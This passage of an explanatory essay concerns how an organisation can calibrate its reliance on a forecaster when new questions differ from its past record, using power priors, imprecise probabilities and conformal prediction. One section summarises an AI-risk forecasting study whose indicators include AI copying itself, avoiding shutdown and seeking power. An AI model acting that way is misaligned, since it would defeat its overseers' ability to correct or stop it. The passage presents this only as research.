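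Each point seems right, but about different events. A country leaving a currency union involves governments, banks and treaties, all of which have long records. When an event has fewer familiar parts, the frequencies of its possible reference classes will be further apart, and their average will mean less. The office can see where its event falls by writing down the classes and their frequencies. Tetlock's advice works well enough if the frequencies run from 2% to 10%, but if they run from one in a million to 50%, the office has mainly learned that it doesn't know how likely the event is.

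The other main reply is that people who have to decide can't avoid probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without any large trials to draw on. It argues that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, and have no alternative when doing nothing is also an option. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million. For an office that cares only about expected cost, buying it makes sense only if the chance of the loss is above 2%. If the office declines, it is acting as if the chance were no higher than that. Colleagues can challenge the estimate if the office writes it down.

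This argument shows only that the office must judge whether the chance is above or below 2%, which is easier than choosing between 3% and 7%. It also doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern, which is political. They think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that officials must be able to explain the numbers they act on. They accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. But a government that declines to act also relies on a belief about the risk that reasonable people can reject.

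*Big Bang, Low Bar* also considers the objection that anyone could block any project by claiming it might cause a terrible enough disaster. It replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider those probabilities guesses.

Sempere takes a position in between. Updating probabilities on evidence works well when the true explanation is among those the forecaster has considered. Sempere suspects that for AI it often isn't, citing the many observers who failed to foresee the rise of large language models. But giving up probabilities could be worse. People who write scenarios instead may assume even more strongly that they know what is coming, and may have no way to notice that all their scenarios are bad. A forecaster who uses probabilities can at least reserve some for "something I haven't thought of", as the fallback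 does.

### Giving a range

The office could also say that the chance is between 1% and 10% instead of choosing one number. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. One of Davidson's reviewers favoured a set of probabilities because a single figure doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

A range costs nothing when all of it points to the same decision. With the $1 million precaution and its break-even point of 2%, a range of 3–10% means buying and a range of 0.1–1% means not buying. A range of 1–10% doesn't settle the matter, and the office then needs another rule:

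- It can take the middle of the range, 5.5%, and buy. But this brings back the single number it was trying to avoid.
- It can plan for the top of the range. At 10% the expected loss is $5 million, so it buys. Under this rule, whoever proposes the highest figure makes the decision.
- It can minimise the largest regret. If the chance is really 1%, buying wastes $0.5 million on average, because the expected loss was only $0.5 million. If it is really 10%, not buying costs an extra $4 million. So it buys.

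The rules sometimes lead to different decisions. If the range were 1–2.4%, planning for the top would still mean buying, because the expected loss there is $1.2 million. Using the middle of the range would mean not buying. The third rule would also mean not buying, because the largest regret would be $0.2 million from not buying and $0.5 million from buying.

Ranges can also be slow to respond to evidence. If the office applies Davidson's formula to first-year chances from 0.1% to 1%, the range after 64 years without the event is 0.09–0.6%. The upper end falls by more than a third, but the lower end barely changes. If the lower end is zero at the start, it stays at zero however many years pass without the event.

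A range is also difficult to score. The Brier score needs one probability, and a forecaster who always answered "between 0 and 100%" could never be wrong. The office can avoid this by recording a single probability for each of the 40 questions, to be scored later, alongside the range and the reference classes behind it. Before debating the exact number, the office should check whether the whole range falls on one side of the decision's break-even point. If it does, the exact number won't change the decision.

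## Learning from the first outcomes and deciding how far to rely

Once some of the 40 questions resolve, the office has direct evidence of how accurate its forecaster is on this kind of question. Suppose ten have resolved and the forecaster got five right. A forecaster that was still 80% accurate would do that badly only about 3% of the time, so its accuracy has probably fallen, but ten results are too few to tell how far.

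### How much the old record should count

If every old answer counts as much as every new one, the forecaster has been right on 325 of 410 questions, or 79%, and the new results have hardly mattered. If the old record counts as only ten questions, eight of them right, the estimate is 13 out of 20, or 65%. In general, if the old record counts as $E$ questions, the estimate is

$$\frac{0.8E + 5}{E + 10}.$$

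Medical statisticians have the same problem when a small trial follows an earlier one, and one of their solutions is the power prior. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* shows that, for yes/no outcomes, this means multiplying the old counts of both outcomes by the same fraction before adding the new ones. Here the fraction is 10/400, or 0.025. The discount also raises the standard deviation of the estimate, from about 2 percentage points for the 79% to about 10 for the 65%, which is more realistic after ten results on a new kind of question.

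A formula for the best weight comes from Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*. For a single unknown rate, such as accuracy, an old record of $N$ questions should count as $E$ questions, where

$$\frac{1}{E} = \frac{1}{N} + 2D, \qquad D = p_0\ln\frac{p_0}{p} + (1-p_0)\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}.$$

$D$ measures the difference between the old accuracy $p_0$ and the new accuracy $p$. The office doesn't know $p$, but it can guess how large a fall is likely:

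| Accuracy expected on the new questions | Old record counts as | Estimate after 5 right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 questions | 79% |
| 75% | 61 questions | 76% |
| 70% | 19 questions | 70% |
| 65% | 9 questions | 64% |

A longer old record would barely help. If accuracy has fallen by ten points, even 4,000 old questions should count as only about 19.

The office can use the held-out kinds of question as a guide to the size of the fall. Their true accuracies differed by about 7 points, and a fall of 7 points gives a weight of about 35 and an estimate of 73%. The 40 questions are probably stranger than any of the held-out kinds, so the office might double the fall to 14 points, which gives a weight of 10 and the estimate of 65% above.

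A rough guess at how much weight to give the old record is good enough, because a moderate error does little harm. According to Reznik, using twice the ideal weight adds only about 0.15 to the total logarithmic score over a long run of new questions. Counting every old case in full can do far more harm. In one of the paper's examples, the old success rate was 30% over 1,000 cases and the new rate was 50%. Over 4,096 new cases, full weight added 67 points to the logarithmic score, while the best weight, which counted the 1,000 cases as about six, added 3. The paper also shows that it is better to count the whole record in part than to keep a few old cases at full weight, because a small selection adds random error of its own. There is no need to keep lowering the weight as results arrive, because the old record's share of the evidence shrinks anyway. With a weight of ten, it supplies half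 the evidence after ten outcomes and a fifth after 40.

The office should write the weight down before it sees any results. Afterwards, people can find reasons for 79% or 50% depending on whether they like the forecaster. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, treats a prespecified prior as essential in any analysis of this type. It adds that choosing the method of borrowing before seeing even the old results can be an advantage. The office has already seen its old results, but it can still fix the weight before it sees the new ones.

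The office can also fix a rule in advance instead of a number. *Rationale and design of two randomized sham-controlled trials of catheter-based renal denervation* describes trials of a treatment for high blood pressure in which the planners chose a curve that would turn the statistical agreement between pilot and new data into a weight, so that a clear disagreement would reduce the pilot's influence. Another option is a mixture, which *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development* describes as widely used protection against a conflict between old and new data. Suppose the office starts with a 50% chance that accuracy is still 80%, and a 50% chance that the old record is irrelevant and any accuracy is equally likely. After five right out of ten, the chance that the old record still applies falls to 23%, and the estimate is 57%. After eight right out of ten, the chance rises to 77%, and the estimate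 is 79%. The mixture therefore discounts the old record heavily only when the new results contradict it, although with ten results a run of bad luck can look like a contradiction.

However the office chooses the weight for the old record, it can check whether the choice matters by varying the weight until its decision changes, as *Evaluating treatments in rare indications warrants a Bayesian approach* suggests. If the office would rely on the forecaster only at an accuracy of 70% or more, its decision changes when the old record counts as 20 questions. Colleagues can then debate whether 400 ordinary questions are more informative than 20 of the new kind would be.

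All of this assumes that the first ten outcomes are typical of the 40, and they may not be. If a question asks whether something will happen by 2030, it can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it can resolve "no" only at the deadline. Suppose the forecaster answers "no" to all 40 questions and two of the events happen in the first year. Its record is then zero out of two, even if it is later proved right about the other 38. The office should therefore score questions with the same deadline together, once the deadline has passed.

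### Which outcomes to look for first

The office can choose which outcomes to investigate, and it can write extra questions that resolve soon. The most useful questions are those on which forecasters disagree. If the office's forecaster gives 80% and a rival gives 40%, a "yes" favours the office's forecaster by 2 to 1 and a "no" favours the rival by 3 to 1. If they give 80% and 78%, neither outcome favours either of them by more than 1.1 to 1.

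For a distant question, the office needs early indicators, meaning events that resolve soon and whose results would change the probability of the distant event. To test a proposed indicator, it can ask the forecaster for the probability of the distant event under each result. If the two probabilities are nearly the same, the indicator is no use.

Good indicators can be very hard to find. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The median worried participant's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The median sceptic's moved from 0.10% to 0.12%.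 Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants searched for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Even if a dozen independent indicators each closed 5% of the remaining gap, more than half of the original gap would be left.

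By the participants' own numbers, a worried person and a sceptic would both learn something from one indicator but would still be far apart. The institute describes a fairly strong indicator for someone who puts the risk at 25% and gives the indicator a 20% chance of occurring. This person would move to 6.2% if it occurred and to 29.7% if it didn't. A comparable indicator for a sceptic at 1% would move that person to 3.37% or 0.41%, depending on whether it occurred. The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best indicators were mostly about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects, which people often discuss, were a weak indicator for both.

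Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put the probability of severe harm from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The answer to a question that resolves by 2030 can do little to settle a disagreement about what happens centuries later.

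Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, and the institute says it is still unclear how far the more accurate side should then be trusted about 2100. Its earlier tournament gives reason for caution, because it found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run views. For its more distant questions, the office would be sensible to write down now how much a good or bad early result would change how far it relies on a judgement, and to expect the change to be small.

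### Conformal prediction

The office may want a guarantee that doesn't depend on trusting the stated probabilities. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns any forecaster's output into a set of answers that should include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

For yes/no questions, the office can score each old question as 1 minus the probability the forecaster gave the true answer. It then takes the 361st smallest of the 400 scores as its cut-off, because 361 is 90% of 401, rounded up. Suppose the cut-off is 0.65. The set for each new question then contains every answer with a probability of at least 35%. An 80% forecast of yes gives the set {yes}. A 60% forecast gives {yes, no}, which always contains the true answer but doesn't narrow it down.

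The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the old questions and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 401, so it has a 361/401 chance, or just over 90%, of being among the 361 smallest. This coverage rate is an average over questions, so the sets can miss more often on hard topics if they miss less often on easy ones.

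If the new questions are different, the argument about ranks fails. If the forecaster gives the true answer less than 35% on a quarter of them, the sets will miss it a quarter of the time, although the office promised a miss rate of 10%. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured such a failure in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, using data on the noise from aircraft wing sections. When they changed the mix of cases, sets built to contain the truth 90% of the time contained it 82.2% of the time.

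Reweighting the old cases to match the new mix, and taking the cut-off from the weighted scores, brought the rate back to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from the new cases before their answers were known. Reweighting works only under covariate shift, and only if the old record contains cases like the new ones.

Reweighting also leaves less data to work with. A common estimate of the effective number of old cases is

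$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of case $i$. If 40 of the office's old questions have a weight of 10 and the other 360 have a weight of 0.1, the 400 questions are worth about 47. When a new question is far from everything in the record, the method usually returns a set with every possible answer. For many of the 40 questions, the office should expect {yes, no}.

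Language models have the same problem. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used exam questions from one subject to set the cut-off for including an answer in a set, then tested it on another subject, for 272 pairs of subjects and 16 models. The sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but every model fell well short on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. The team then gave more weight to old questions whose meaning was closer to the new subject, and limited the weight of the new question so that the sets didn't grow to include every answer. This raised the rate for every model but made the sets modestly larger. They warn that a larger set doesn't mean the model itself has become more reliable.

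The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) ran eight small models and varied only the temperature and the precision with which the computer stores each model's numbers. In one test, sets with a 90% target contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used to choose the cut-off. With other settings, the average was 63.9% and the worst case was 50.8%. Some mismatches had little effect and others made the sets too cautious, so the office can't apply a standard correction. A safe but wasteful remedy is to find a cut-off for each setting and use the one that gives the largest sets. An office that rents its forecaster should at least ask the supplier to announce such changes.

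### Adjusting the sets as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid making assumptions about the shift by correcting the sets after every outcome. The target miss rate $\alpha$ stays fixed, while a working rate $\alpha_t$ determines the size of the next set:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 if it contained it, and $\gamma$ is the step size. Take a target of 10%, a step size of 0.05 and a working rate that also starts at 10%:

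- After a miss, the working rate becomes $0.1 + 0.05(0.1 - 1) = 0.055$. The next cut-off is stricter about misses, so the next set is larger or the same size.
- After a hit, the working rate becomes $0.1 + 0.05(0.1 - 0) = 0.105$, and the next set can be slightly smaller.

Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working rate is stable when one set in ten misses. If the rate falls below zero, the set includes every answer, so it cannot miss.

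Over $T$ questions, the observed miss rate must be within

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

of the target, whatever happens in the world. With the numbers above, this is $19/T$. Over 1,900 questions, the miss rate is within one percentage point of 10%. Over 40 questions, the margin is 47.5 points, so the sets could miss more than half the time without breaking the guarantee. A larger step gives a tighter margin and adapts faster, but it makes the sets swing between too large and too small.

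The guarantee therefore applies over the long run and does not cover the next question. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the ordinary guarantee for this reason. The method worked well on the share prices that Gibbs and Candès studied, where every trading day supplies an outcome. During the 2008 financial crisis, sets with a fixed rate failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive sets kept close to 90% coverage over two-year periods. The office has 40 questions, which may all resolve at about the same time, so it would benefit little. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), still lists calibration under distribution shift among the problems that future research has to solve.

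### When to ignore the forecaster, and whom to ask instead

Another approach is to use only the forecaster's confident answers. For example, if answers with at least 85% confidence were right 90% of the time on the old questions, the office acts on those and ignores the rest. But this threshold becomes less reliable when the questions change. Confidence usually falls less than accuracy, so many wrong answers will still pass.

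The office should also choose carefully which error rate to control. Some methods limit the chance that the forecaster both answers and is wrong. If it answers ten of 100 questions and gets five wrong, that chance is only 5%, but half of its answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that accuracy on the answered questions is more useful, since users can see when a model has answered.

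The threshold can change as outcomes arrive. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents a method that uses partial feedback to learn when a language model should abstain. It aims to limit errors among the answers given while abstaining as little as possible. The office has an easier task because it will eventually learn the answer to every question that can resolve. It should record and score the forecasts it ignored too. Otherwise it won't know whether its threshold is rejecting good forecasts.

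If the office ignores the forecaster's answer, it often passes the question to a person, who may be no better at answering it. Suppose the forecaster is unsure about 15 of the 40 questions and would get 55% of those 15 right, while the office's experts would get 60%. Asking the experts would add less than one right answer on average. People are most useful when they can obtain information that the forecaster lacks, for instance by telephoning someone involved. To test whether the experts help, the office can have them answer a sample of the questions before they see the forecaster's answers, and score both on the same outcomes.

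### Matching reliance to the decision

The accuracy the office needs depends on what it would gain or lose. If acting on a right answer gains $G$ and acting on a wrong one loses $L$, acting is worthwhile on average when accuracy is above $L/(G+L)$. Suppose a right answer gains $100,000. If the office can reverse the decision and limit its loss to $50,000, it needs an accuracy of only 33%. If the decision is permanent and a mistake costs $400,000, it needs 80%. With an estimated accuracy of 65%, the office can reasonably start with the reversible decision and use the outcomes to decide whether to go further. Waiting has drawbacks too, and some opportunities won't last until the questions resolve.

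For larger decisions, the office should look for an action that still works if the forecaster is much worse than hoped. Here are three options, with average gains in thousands of dollars:

| Action | Gain if right, loss if wrong | Accuracy 79% | Accuracy 65% | Accuracy 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast fully | +100, −200 | 37.0 | −5.0 | −50.0 |
| Follow it with a hedge | +60, −50 | 36.9 | 21.5 | 5.0 |
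| Ignore it | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hedge costs almost nothing if the old record is still a good guide, and it still makes money if the forecaster is no better than a coin toss. The office therefore doesn't have to settle whether accuracy is 79% or 65%. Real decisions seldom offer such an option, but an office that is arguing about the exact accuracy should first look for an action that makes sense at either figure.

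### A checklist for the office

Before any of the 40 questions resolve:

1. Write down how the 40 questions differ from the 400, and check that the forecaster beat a simple base rate on each old topic.
2. Record its probability for every question, alongside a range from several reference classes.
3. Ask it linked questions, such as the same event with a later deadline, and look into any contradictions.
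4. Test it on whole kinds of old question, especially events that had no precedent at the time.
5. Use the results to choose how many questions the old record should count as, and write the number down. If nothing suggests a better figure, ten is a reasonable start.
6. Choose a few early indicators, and note how far each result would move the main forecast.
7. Work out the accuracy each decision needs. For now, take only those that can be reversed or that would still pay at 50%.

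As the questions resolve:

8. Score "yes" and "no" answers separately, in batches with the same deadline, and include the forecasts that nobody used.
9. Update the estimate with the weight already chosen, and treat outcomes with a common cause as one or two results.
10. Move on to larger decisions only when the estimate is clearly above the accuracy they need, and go back to smaller ones if it falls below.
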